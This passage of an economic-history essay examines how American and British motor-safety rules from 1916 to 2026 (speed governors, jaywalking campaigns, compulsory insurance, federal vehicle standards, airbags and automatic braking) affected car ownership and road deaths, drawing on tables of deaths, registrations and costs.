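None of these studies includes safety law as a variable, so they can only suggest a rough limit on its effect. In their working paper, Cheng and colleagues still find a gap of 2.3 to 1 after equalising incomes and costs. They attribute it to roads, filling stations and repair shops, so differences in motor law could explain only part of it. The law's effect could be larger if richer countries also had laws that suited motorists better, because the model would then attribute some of that effect to income.

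The price elasticity gives a rough idea of how compliance costs could have affected ownership. If it was 3.8, a rule that added $10 of equipment to a $348 Model T would have cut ownership by about 10 percent. With an elasticity of one, the drop would have been about 3 percent. A costly product standard could therefore have noticeably reduced ownership of the cheapest cars.

Flink suggests that lenient American law kept cars cheap. Local safety standards could have made European makes more expensive, but redesigning the Model T to meet them can't be the main reason it cost so much more in Paris or Hamburg than in America. Ford was unwilling to adapt the car to foreign markets, and for some time after the war would not even make one in Britain with the steering wheel on the right.

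## Road deaths, traffic codes and compulsory insurance, 1916 to 1935

By the early 1920s, millions of American families could afford a car at Ford's prices, and motor vehicles were killing more people almost every year. Cities held safety parades with floats carrying cars dressed up as demons. If fear ever slowed the spread of the car, or rules that calmed fear ever sped it up, the effect is most likely to show up in these years.

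### Deaths and registrations rose together

FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives American road deaths for each year, with estimates of how far people drove:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | Registered vehicles (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 7,766 | 30.0 | 3.6 |
| 1917 | 9,630 | 31.4 | 5.1 |
| 1918 | 10,390 | 28.1 | 6.2 |
| 1919 | 10,896 | 24.7 | 7.6 |
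| 1920 | 12,155 | 25.5 | 9.2 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.1 | 10.5 |
| 1922 | 14,859 | 22.0 | 12.3 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| 1924 | 18,400 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 1925 | 20,771 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
| 1926 | 22,194 | 15.8 | 22.2 |
| 1927 | 24,470 | 15.4 | 23.3 |
| 1928 | 26,557 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| 1929 | 29,592 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.1 | 26.7 |
| 1931 | 31,963 | 14.8 | 26.1 |
| 1932 | 27,979 | 14.0 | 24.4 |
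| 1933 | 29,746 | 14.8 | 24.2 |
| 1934 | 34,240 | 15.9 | 25.3 |
| 1935 | 34,494 | 15.1 | 26.5 |

Between 1916 and 1929 road deaths almost quadrupled, while registrations rose more than sevenfold and the death rate per mile halved. The deaths do not seem to have put many buyers off. Registrations fell only from 1931 to 1933, when incomes had collapsed. In 1934 deaths jumped by 15 percent, and the next year registrations rose by 5 percent. Growth in registrations slowed from 23 percent in 1923 to 5 percent in 1927. Fear could have played some part, but growth normally slows as a market fills up, and driving was becoming safer per mile over the same years.

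Car buyers also faced less danger than pedestrians. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), an article on the fight over who belonged in city streets, reports that about three in four people killed in city traffic were pedestrians. According to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, half of those pedestrians were under 16. Most of the harm therefore fell on people outside the car, so voters, juries and city councils were a likelier threat to the car than nervous customers.

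### Cincinnati votes on a 25 mph car

That threat seemed most serious in Cincinnati. In 1917 the city limited cars to 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph in residential areas, and in return told pedestrians to keep to the sidewalks and crosswalks. Motorists generally ignored the limits. In June 1922 a committee began collecting signatures for an ordinance that would require every car in the city to have a governor, a device limiting its speed to 25 mph. This was a product standard, so the police would not have had to catch speeders.

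Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* identifies the people behind the campaign. Eli Frankenstein, a lawyer, chaired the committee, which included two railway employees, a letter carrier and the president of a rubber company. All of the campaign's money, $1,392.66, came from Walter Pentlarge, who ran a firm that made barrel bungs. Pentlarge was a motorist, and in 1915 his car had hit a four-year-old boy who ran into the street.

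Local car interests organised the opposition. Days before the vote, the trade journal Motor Age warned dealers that if they did not help to regulate traffic, "some day traffic will regulate your bank account." The Citizens' Campaign Committee raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, and the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all backed it. Estate agents predicted that property values would plummet. Full-page advertisements claimed that the ordinance would build a wall around the city, since visitors would need governors too. Opponents also pointed out that drivers could get around a governor by coasting downhill in neutral.

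In November 1923 Cincinnati's voters rejected the ordinance by 92,427 to 14,012. Norton writes that 42,000 people had signed petitions for it, so at most about a third of them voted for it. Some may have signed only to get the question on the ballot, and some may not have been able to vote. The opponents outspent the supporters by five to one, which probably widened the margin. But they spent only about eight cents for each vote they won, which seems too little to have turned a sympathetic city into one that voted 87 percent against.

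The opponents had a reasonable case against a rule for one city. A 25 mph cap was higher than the limits of 1917, so it would not have slowed law-abiding drivers in town, but the governor would also have held them to 25 mph outside the city. Deaths in Cincinnati rose from 103 in 1923 to 157 in 1929, a 52 percent increase, compared with 66 percent nationwide. Nobody knows how many of the Cincinnati deaths governors would have prevented.

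### How the pedestrian became a jaywalker

Norton (2008) argues in *Fighting Traffic* that Americans had to change their idea of what a street was for before engineers could rebuild cities for cars. Around 1910 most people, including many motorists, thought streets were not for fast driving and blamed fast drivers for the consequences. Most judges upheld the pedestrian's right to the roadway, and juries tended to make the motorist pay. Speed was the main reason to buy a car, so a city that held cars to the pace of horses took away much of their value.

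According to Norton, carmakers, dealers and motor clubs learned from the Cincinnati petition that they had to win the car a legitimate place in the city. Some had seen this earlier. In 1920 Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that publicity about accidents could bring "almost unbearable restrictions." He wanted campaigns to focus less on speeders and more on "jay walkers." A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too simple to know how to walk in a city.

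Many people first heard the word "jaywalking" during the safety weeks that cities held with help from local car interests. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and in 1923 New York gave out 600,000 of these cards. At a New York parade, a slow Model T repeatedly hit a clown from behind while the crowd laughed. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented the large carmakers except Ford, set up a free accident news service. Reporters filled in its forms, and the Chamber sent back statistics on who was to blame. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who proposed the service, had announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault.

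Newspaper coverage changed within months. Five big newspapers used the word "jaywalker" in 124 articles in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. He suspected that much of this was "a smoke screen, to hide motordom's own shortcomings."

Los Angeles turned the campaign into law. A commission led by Paul Hoffman, Studebaker's top salesman in the region, hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to write a traffic code. From January 1925, pedestrians downtown had to use the crosswalks and obey the signals, and where there was no signal they had to raise a hand to stop traffic. The city's earlier rules for pedestrians had failed, so the local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement and ran radio talks the week before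 it began. Police then blew whistles at offenders and mostly avoided arrests, which kept the rules out of courts that might have struck them down. The club also surveyed sites for tunnels under busy roads near schools, after voters approved a bond issue to pay for them.

### Hoover's conferences and the Uniform Vehicle Code

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, addressed the problem nationally through the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety. He preferred cooperation among trade associations to government regulation. According to Pinski, a committee set up after the first meeting had a lawyer from the Automobile Club of Southern California draft a model state law. The committee presented the Uniform Vehicle Code, which included a model licensing act, at the second meeting in March 1926. Motor clubs lobbied their legislatures to adopt the code.

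The code offered uniform rules without the federal law that motorists had failed to win before 1914. It probably made driving across state lines quicker and safer, but there was no clear improvement in safety nationally. Deaths per mile fell by nearly half in the ten years before the code and by only 4 percent from 1926 to 1935. The national rate is only a rough measure of the code's effect, because states adopted it at different times and enforced it unevenly.

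The conference's director, A. B. Barber, offered better numbers for licensing. Pinski reproduces figures published in 1930 on growth between 1921 and 1930:

| State law | Growth in deaths | Growth in registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with an examination | 127% | 223% |
| Licence for a fee only | 224% | 175% |
| No licence | 347% | 242% |

According to these figures, deaths per vehicle fell by about 30 percent in the states that examined drivers and rose by about 30 percent in the states with no licences. They also show ownership growing slightly faster in the states without licences, the opposite of what the trust story predicts. The figures cannot be quite right, because registrations grew faster in all three groups than the 155 percent that FHWA records for the whole country. Whoever compiled them must have used a different starting year or counted different vehicles. The states with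 examinations were also mostly in the crowded north-east, where people had owned cars for longer.

### Did moving the blame protect the car?

Norton's history supports an unusual version of the brakes story. The rules on pedestrians cleared the roadway for cars, which made cars more useful in cities. They also redirected public anger that might have led to speed governors or very low speed limits. On this view, the rules made the public more tolerant of cars by changing whom people blamed, without requiring cars to become safer.

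The political danger was probably real. In 1926 the magazine American City asked police chiefs whether their cities should require governors, and 318 said yes and 161 said no. In 1921 the automobile club in Los Angeles had fought a proposal to put governors on lorries. Graham's and Hayes's statements make it fairly clear what the industry wanted from safety campaigns.

It is much less clear that the campaigns put more cars on the road. Registrations had already quadrupled between 1916 and 1923, before the Los Angeles code, and they grew more slowly afterwards. Some of the highest levels of ownership were in farm states, where few people competed for street space, and Norton limits the argument to densely built areas. Norton also admits that most pedestrians kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe, and that drivers cleared the streets largely because people on foot were afraid of them.

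Other historians think the public simply wanted cars. In a study of Los Angeles, Scott Bottles concluded that "the public decided" to favour driving over mass transit. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the automobile club's campaign there, admitted that pedestrian rules were easy to sell to a population that was already "motor-minded." The Cincinnati vote is also a problem for Norton's argument, since voters sided with the motorists before the industry began its national effort to change their minds. The campaigns most likely affected how fast people could drive in cities more than how many people bought a car.

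The rules do not seem to have made Californians much safer. According to Pinski, road deaths in the state rose by 70 percent between 1922 and 1927. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Registrations, by States, 1900* (1997) shows that its vehicles increased by 93 percent, so deaths per vehicle fell by about 12 percent, compared with 13 percent nationally. A benefit confined to Los Angeles could still not show up in the state's total.

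### Making the maker and the driver pay

The courts had meanwhile shifted some responsibility to manufacturers. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), New York's highest court ruled for Donald MacPherson, who had bought a Buick from a dealer and was injured when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and failed to inspect it properly. Under the older rule, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct customer, here the dealer, unless the product was dangerous by nature, such as a poison.

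Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended the exception to cars. He held that a maker owes care to people other than its direct customer if its product will endanger them when carelessly made and it knows they will use the product without testing it again. Earlier, a Georgia court had called cars harmless in themselves and blamed their drivers. Cardozo's ruling made carmakers responsible for carelessly built cars, and courts in other states adopted the same principle over the following decades.

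The ruling could plausibly have built buyer trust, but any effect is hard to find. American registrations grew by 45 percent in 1916 and 41 percent in 1917, and a change in one state's law would not show in those totals. Few car buyers had probably heard of the case. A buyer still had to prove that the maker had been careless, and the ruling did nothing for pedestrians hit by speeding drivers in cars without defects.

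That pedestrian could collect compensation only if the driver could pay. A 1926 New Zealand newspaper article, *Compulsory Insurance*, reported an estimate that only a quarter of American motor vehicles were insured. Massachusetts had been studying the problem since 1919. Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* quotes the officials who examined two early bills as explaining that the bills rested on the theory that the state "can and ought to require" drivers to protect the public against the injuries they caused. In 1925 the legislature passed a law that, from 1927, required anyone registering a vehicle to prove that they could pay for injuries.

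The motor industry opposed compulsory insurance rather than welcoming it as a way to win over the public. Another New Zealand article, also called *Compulsory Insurance*, lists the objections that the American automobile chamber raised in early 1927. The chamber argued that insurance would remove the fear of financial loss that kept reckless drivers in check, an early version of the risk compensation argument. It also put the cost at $30 a car, nearly three times the average registration fee in 1921.

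At first the cost seems to have mattered. The Spectator (1927) reported a marked fall in the number of cars licensed in Massachusetts in the first two months of the year, and a slump in used cars, presumably because a cheap car was not worth the premium. It added that owners could get a cheaper premium, and perhaps avoid a property tax, if they registered later in the year. The figures for whole years mostly avoid that problem. Neither Connecticut nor Maine required every owner to carry insurance, and FHWA's registrations allow a comparison:

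| Growth in registered vehicles | 1926 | 1927 | 1928 | 1929 | 1926 to 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 7.1% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 24.3% |
| Connecticut | 6.2% | 5.9% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 24.8% |
| Maine | 7.9% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 6.9% | 23.1% |
| United States | 10.6% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 20.5% |

If the number of vehicles in Massachusetts had grown as fast as in Connecticut in 1927, the state would have had about 28,000 more, or 4 percent. By 1930 the gap had closed. Compulsory insurance probably delayed some purchases and pushed some old cars off the road for a year or two, but these figures show no lasting effect in either direction. If insurance had greatly increased car ownership by making the public more tolerant of cars, Massachusetts would have moved past its neighbours.

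Injury claims surged, so critics soon blamed the law for more accidents. Decades later, Massachusetts drivers still generated more claims per car than drivers in New Jersey or Connecticut. Neither fact shows that people drove worse, because victims have much more reason to claim when the driver is certain to be insured.

### Britain drops its speed limit and brings one back

The Road Traffic Act 1930 abolished Britain's 20 mph limit for cars, in force since 1904, and made insurance against injuring other people compulsory. It also created the Highway Code and introduced driving tests, for disabled drivers only. A speaker in the House of Lords explained in 1932 that everybody had disobeyed the old limit, and that keeping it had brought the law into contempt. The Act's supporters did not claim that faster cars would be safer.

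The Road Traffic Act 1934 imposed a 30 mph speed limit in built-up areas and provided for marked pedestrian crossings. It also required new drivers to pass a test from June 1935. The motoring organisations resisted further legislation, while the Pedestrians' Association, founded in 1929, campaigned for it. Half of the people who died on the roads were pedestrians, and three quarters of those died in built-up areas.

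| Year | Private cars, approximate (millions) | Road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 0.68 | 4,886 |
| 1930 | 1.06 | 7,305 |
| 1934 | 1.31 | 7,343 |
| 1938 | 1.94 | 6,648 |

The number of cars grew by about 12 percent a year before the first Act, between 5 and 6 percent a year after it, and about 10 percent a year after the second. Growth was slowest in the years without a speed limit, but those were also the years of the Depression, so these figures don't show that the limit helped. The comparison with America is a little more useful. Between 1930 and 1934 the number of British cars grew by 24 percent, even though owners now had to buy insurance, while American registrations fell by 6 percent. The slump was much deeper in America, but compulsory insurance can't have slowed the spread of cars in Britain much.

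British deaths fell slightly in 1931, the first full year without a speed limit, perhaps because so few drivers had been obeying it. In 1935 they fell by about 11 percent, to roughly 6,500, while American deaths rose by 1 percent. British deaths then stayed near that level until 1938, although Britain had 50 percent more cars by then than in 1934. This is better evidence that rules saved lives than anything in the American figures, but the new speed limit, the crossings and the driving test were introduced so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The test can't have done much in the first year, because it applied only to people who had recently started to drive.

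It was also the part of the Act most likely to discourage buyers, because it made driving harder to take up for people without a car. Yet the number of private cars grew by about 13 percent in 1935 and 11 percent in 1936, as incomes recovered.

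## The US Safety Act of 1966 and federal vehicle standards

Most American households already owned a car when Congress first regulated how manufacturers built them. The 1960 census found that more than three quarters of households had a vehicle, and by 1966 there were 487 motor vehicles for every 1,000 people, according to the Department of Energy. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 therefore cannot explain why Americans took up the car. At most, it affected how a mature market kept growing and how safe and expensive cars were.

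### Ford sells safety in 1956

Carmakers had long believed that safety does not sell, and they often cited Ford's 1956 campaign as evidence. Every Ford that year had stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a recessed centre, meant to reduce injuries to drivers thrown against it. Buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford, and people in Detroit joked that Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Ford soon played down safety in its advertising.

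The sales figures don't support the joke. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, by about 1.7 million cars to 1.45 million. In 1956 the totals were about 1.57 million and 1.41 million, so Ford's output fell by about 3 percent while Chevrolet's fell by about 8 percent. The campaign evidently didn't drive buyers away. But nothing suggests that it drew in many people who had avoided buying a car for fear of injury, which would have to be true for the buyer trust argument to hold.

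### Nader, the detectives and the Senate

Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in late 1965. Its best-known chapter blamed the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension for rollovers. Much of the rest of the book was about what engineers called the second collision, in which the people in a crashing car hit its interior. Nader argued that manufacturers knew how to make that collision survivable but chose to spend the money on styling.

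General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They questioned acquaintances about his sex life and politics and, as Third Bit recounts, arranged for women to try to entrap him. In March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologised before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the Act that summer with no votes against it in either chamber.

The scandal probably strengthened the law rather than caused it. President Johnson had asked Congress for a vehicle safety bill a few weeks before Roche apologised, and deaths in cars and light trucks had risen by 30 percent in five years. But Johnson's bill only allowed the government to set standards, while the final Act required it to.

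Buyers who distrusted the Corvair apparently bought other cars rather than none at all. Corvair production fell from about 237,000 in the 1965 model year to about 104,000 in 1966. Ford's new Mustang must also have drawn some buyers away, so Nader's book can't have caused the whole drop. Meanwhile, the number of vehicles per 1,000 people rose by 4.7 percent in 1966, the fastest growth since 1955.

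### From proposal to recall

The Act told the government to write standards that were practicable, objective and necessary for safety. The job now belongs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a standard goes through these stages:

1. NHTSA publishes a proposal and invites comments. It sometimes publishes an earlier notice asking whether a standard is needed at all.
2. It issues a final rule, which usually sets a test and the result a vehicle must achieve, and gives makers several years to comply.
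3. Manufacturers and others can petition the agency to reconsider, and can ask a federal appeal court to overturn the rule.
4. Each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. The government does not approve a model before it goes on sale, but it buys some cars and tests them.
5. If vehicles fail a standard, or have a dangerous defect that no standard covers, the maker must recall them. Since 1974 it has had to repair them free of charge.

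The Act also pre-empts state rules, which motorists had failed to get Congress to do before the First World War. Where a federal standard covers a point, a state may enforce its own standard only if the two are identical. This was useful to manufacturers because several states had already begun to require lap belts.

Writing a standard can take nearly two decades. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) gives the example of electric vehicles. NHTSA asked in 1991 what standards they might need, proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2010.

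The first standards arrived much faster because the agency adapted most of them from existing government standards, including those for cars the government bought. They took effect on 1 January 1968. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in cars of the 1966 to 1968 model years. Many of those cars were built before any federal standard applied, so state laws, government purchasing and the makers' own decisions must have produced part of the improvement.

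### Ownership before and after

Vehicles per 1,000 people grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year from 1961 to 1967 and by 3.6 percent a year from 1967 to 1973, the six years after the standards began. The small increase is weak evidence that the standards sped up the spread of the car, because baby boomers were reaching driving age and incomes were rising. It is stronger evidence that the standards didn't put many people off buying a car, since that should have slowed growth unless those other changes hid the effect.

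The early standards were also cheap. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, estimated the cost for NHTSA from studies in which contractors took vehicles apart, priced each component and multiplied the total by 1.51 to cover overheads and dealers' margins. FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Simons counted only equipment beyond what every 1965 car had, and divided it into what makers fitted voluntarily and what they fitted because of the standards. The table sets those costs, in 2019 dollars, beside an estimate of lives saved in each year:

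| Year | Voluntary, per car | Due to standards, per car | Total per car | Lives saved by safety technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $258 | $94 | $352 | 816 |
| 1976 | $280 | $327 | $607 | 3,240 |
| 1986 | $291 | $315 | $605 | 8,531 |
| 1990 | $352 | $559 | $912 | 11,761 |
| 1995 | $607 | $941 | $1,548 | 16,265 |
| 2010 | $845 | $1,424 | $2,270 | 26,695 |
| 2019 | $823 | $1,604 | $2,428 | |

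The $2,428 of safety equipment in an average 2019 car made up 9.2 percent of its price, with about 6 percent due to standards. If a one percent rise in price cuts sales by one percent, the standards reduced new car sales by roughly 6 percent. The true loss would be smaller, because most buyers place some value on airbags and working brakes. The effect on ownership would be smaller still, since people can keep an old car longer.

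### What the lives-saved figure counts

Charles Kahane, a statistician who ran NHTSA's evaluations for many years, reports in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015) that the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. In a summary paper, he estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives over those years.

Kahane estimated how many lives safety technologies had saved by working backwards from recorded deaths. Suppose that 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with airbags, seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact. Earlier studies had found that airbags cut the risk of death for such drivers by about 25 percent, so without airbags 510 would have died. Without seat belts as well, 879 would have died, and with the rigid steering columns of 1960, the total would have been 1,000. The three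 technologies together therefore saved 619 lives. Kahane did this for every type of crash, vehicle and technology in the national records.

The method is a sensible way to estimate how many more people would have died if they had driven the same miles, in the same way, in cars with 1960 equipment and no belts. It does not address whether safer cars made people drive less carefully, a separate dispute that began with the economist Sam Peltzman. Kahane's figures also imply that the death rate per mile would have fallen by more than half even without the safety technologies, because of changes such as better roads, better medical care and less drunk driving.

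Kahane's count of 613,501 lives saved includes the effects of equipment that makers fitted before a standard required it and of improvements that no standard ever required, such as devices that tighten a seat belt at the start of a crash, so not all of those lives can be credited to the Safety Act. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) tried to isolate the effect of the standards. They assumed that, without a standard, the share of vehicles with a technology would have stayed where it was just before NHTSA proposed the standard. If 30 percent of cars had the equipment then and all of them had it two years later, they credited the standard with the other 70 percent.

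On that basis, carmakers would have provided 37 percent of the benefits from 1968 to 2019 anyway, and the standards account for the other 63 percent. These percentages are shares of the benefits' dollar value, which includes injuries, but if the same split applies to lives saved, the standards saved about 385,000 of Kahane's 613,501 lives.

This is probably too generous to the standards, because it assumes that technologies would have stopped spreading without government action. Some would surely have kept spreading as they got cheaper. There are also errors in the other direction, since a maker might fit equipment early because it expects a rule, and Simons and colleagues point out that some early equipment may not have met the final standard. It seems safe to say that the standards saved several hundred thousand lives, though the exact share depends as much on assumptions as on evidence.

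The benefits far exceed the costs on any of these assumptions. Simons and colleagues put the total cost at just over $1 trillion, including the extra fuel needed to carry the equipment. They value the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion counting only economic losses such as medical bills and lost work. Kahane's earlier *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards* estimated a cost of about $544,000 for each life saved in 2002.

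Almost all of those lives belonged to people inside the vehicles. Only 2,936 of the 613,501, or about half a percent, were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. For nearly half a century, federal standards did very little to reduce harm to people outside the vehicle. Protecting drivers with features such as collapsible steering columns gave pedestrians no more reason to tolerate cars.

Kahane suggests that the technologies may also have protected driving by preventing deaths. Without them, deaths in cars and light trucks could have reached about 61,000 a year by 2005, almost twice the actual number. Kahane thinks the public might then have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have avoided driving at the riskiest hours. This is plausible, and about the strongest argument that the 1966 Act helped sustain mass motoring. But it is speculative, and Cincinnati's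 voters rejected speed governors by a wide margin in the 1920s even though American road deaths were rising.

### The car that would not start

Cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but most people didn't wear them. NHTSA therefore looked for protection that worked without the occupant's help, which in practice meant airbags. Manufacturers objected to the cost and argued that the technology was not ready. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon in person. The agency postponed its airbag deadline and, for the 1974 model year, let manufacturers fit belts with an interlock instead. The interlock stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up.

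Nearly every 1974 car had a seat belt interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front buckled up. It used a weight sensor in the seat, so a bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting. Drivers were furious, and some cut the wires or fastened the belts permanently behind them.

The interlock nevertheless seems to have increased belt use. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, observed that about six in ten drivers of 1974 models wore belts, compared with about three in ten in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. Congress abolished the requirement anyway in October 1974, about fourteen months after it took effect. It also limited warning buzzers to eight seconds and gave itself the power to veto a future airbag rule.

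The interlock was probably not the main cause of the 23 percent fall in new car sales between the 1973 and 1974 model years, from 11.4 million to 8.9 million. An oil embargo began in October 1973 and a recession followed. Sales fell again, to 8.6 million, in the 1975 model year, even though buyers no longer had to put up with the interlock. They recovered in 1976 as the economy did.

The interlock made the public lose patience with the agency, but not with cars. It annoyed drivers, who could vote. A standard for steering columns required nothing of drivers, and hardly any of them knew it existed. The interlock was formally a product standard, but in practice it worked like a rule for drivers that the car enforced every time they started it.

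NHTSA is still cautious about seat belt rules. In early 2025 it issued a rule requiring warnings for unbelted rear passengers and longer-lasting warnings for the front seats. According to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, the agency has since delayed both requirements until September 2028, a two-year delay for the front seats, after manufacturers complained about the deadlines.

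### Airbags and the Supreme Court

The dispute over airbags continued through four presidencies. In 1977 the Carter administration ordered manufacturers to phase in either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically, starting with the 1982 model year. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. It argued that manufacturers planned to comply mostly with detachable automatic belts, which people would detach, so the rule would cost a great deal and save few lives.

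State Farm, a large car insurer that had to pay for injuries, challenged the cancellation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency had acted unlawfully. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, and it gave no reason for not doing so. Five justices also found that it was too quick to conclude that the belts would not work. The court observed that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. The decision established that an agency must justify withdrawing a rule with the same kind of reasoning it needs to adopt one, but the court did not order anyone to install airbags.

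The government's next rule, in 1984, phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year. The requirement would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed laws by 1989 requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers promptly paid for a campaign for such laws, which would have moved the burden from the manufacturer to the driver. Many states made wearing belts compulsory, but not enough of them passed laws that met the conditions, so the automatic protection rule survived.

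Those state laws led to the largest gain in Kahane's series, with lives saved rising from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. Belts account for more than half of all the lives saved since 1960. A product standard had put belts into cars in 1968, but most of their potential went unrealised for some fifteen years, until laws required people to wear them and police enforced those laws.

Airbags spread partly because manufacturers discovered that people wanted them. Chrysler, by then run by Iacocca, put driver airbags in all its American-built cars by 1990 and advertised them heavily, although automatic belts would have satisfied the law. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. Chrysler's advertising is the best support for Wilson's claim, in the Third Bit essay, that safety features become selling points once a rule is in force. But a buyer who chooses one car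 over another for its airbag does not add to total car sales. Sales of cars and light trucks fell from 15.2 million in 1988 to 12.5 million in 1991, a period that included a recession, even as airbags became more common.

### Did the agency give up on standards?

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that NHTSA had retreated from the task Congress gave it, which was to study crashes and force manufacturers to build safer cars. By the mid-1970s the agency was concentrating on recalls instead. Mashaw and Harfst blamed this largely on the courts, which examined new standards closely and sent several back. In 1972, for example, a federal appeals court stopped the airbag rule because the agency had not described its test dummy precisely enough. Judges were much friendlier to recalls, which resembled the cases they were used to, with a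 faulty product and a company to blame. Mashaw and Harfst criticized the shift because they found little evidence that recalls prevented many deaths.

The cost estimates fit this account well up to the late 1980s. The equipment that standards added to an average car cost $327 in 1976 and $315 in 1986. Part of this decline is the usual fall in the cost of making the same parts, but a busy agency would have added enough new requirements to outweigh it. The figure then tripled by 1995 and has kept rising. The book would have been a poor prediction of the next thirty years, which brought standards for side impacts, stability control and stronger roofs. Mashaw and Harfst returned to the subject in 2017 and argued that NHTSA's later rules mostly required technology that manufacturers were already introducing. Congress also ordered several of the important rules.

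Their explanation has critics too. Jason and Susan Yackee (2012) tested the wider theory that courts and procedures have made federal rule-making painfully slow, and found little sign of it in decades of Interior Department rules. That department doesn't regulate anything as technical or expensive as a car, however, so NHTSA may still be a special case. The GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary disputes that relying on recalls is a failure. It argues that recalls let the government act on unforeseen dangers, and that detailed standards can delay improvements. Its example is cameras that replace side mirrors, which were available in Europe from 2016 but not in the United States, where the standard is written for mirrors.

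### The automatic braking rule

Manufacturers introduced automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver fails to react to an obstacle, well before any federal requirement. In 2016 twenty of them promised NHTSA and IIHS to fit it to at least 95 percent of their cars and light trucks. They have now met the last deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The promise was modest, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph.

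NHTSA's standard, FMVSS 127, is far more demanding. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) recount in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that Congress ordered a standard in 2021 and the agency issued it in May 2024. From September 2029, new vehicles would have to avoid hitting a car in front at speeds of up to 62 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The agency expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Unlike most of its predecessors, it would directly protect people outside the vehicle.

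Manufacturers petitioned the agency to reconsider the automatic emergency braking rule, and in November 2024 it made small changes to the warning signals and one of the tests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents the manufacturers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new Trump administration reconsidered the rule.

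On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. It also asks for evidence on cars that brake when nothing is there, and quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the extra time will produce systems "trusted by American drivers." Morrison is defending the delay as a way to build trust, and a car that brakes hard for no reason would alarm drivers much more than the seat-belt interlock, which kept cars from starting.

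Safety groups don't accept this. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of the technology and the industry had more than five years to prepare. It also questions delaying the rule while the government speeds up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence against the delay, since a system that passes the 2016 test could be far from passing the new one, but that gap is also why the new standard matters. The two-year extension is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, and the legal deadline remains 1 September 2029 until NHTSA adopts it.

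## Do drivers cancel out safety gains? Peltzman and his critics

Kahane's count of lives saved leaves open whether safer cars changed how people drove. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to the new federal standards by driving faster or less carefully, which cancelled the whole safety gain. Arati Prabhakar described the same behaviour as an advantage when she said that good brakes let you go faster. In Peltzman's model, that behaviour also puts pedestrians at greater risk.

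### A driver who trades safety for speed

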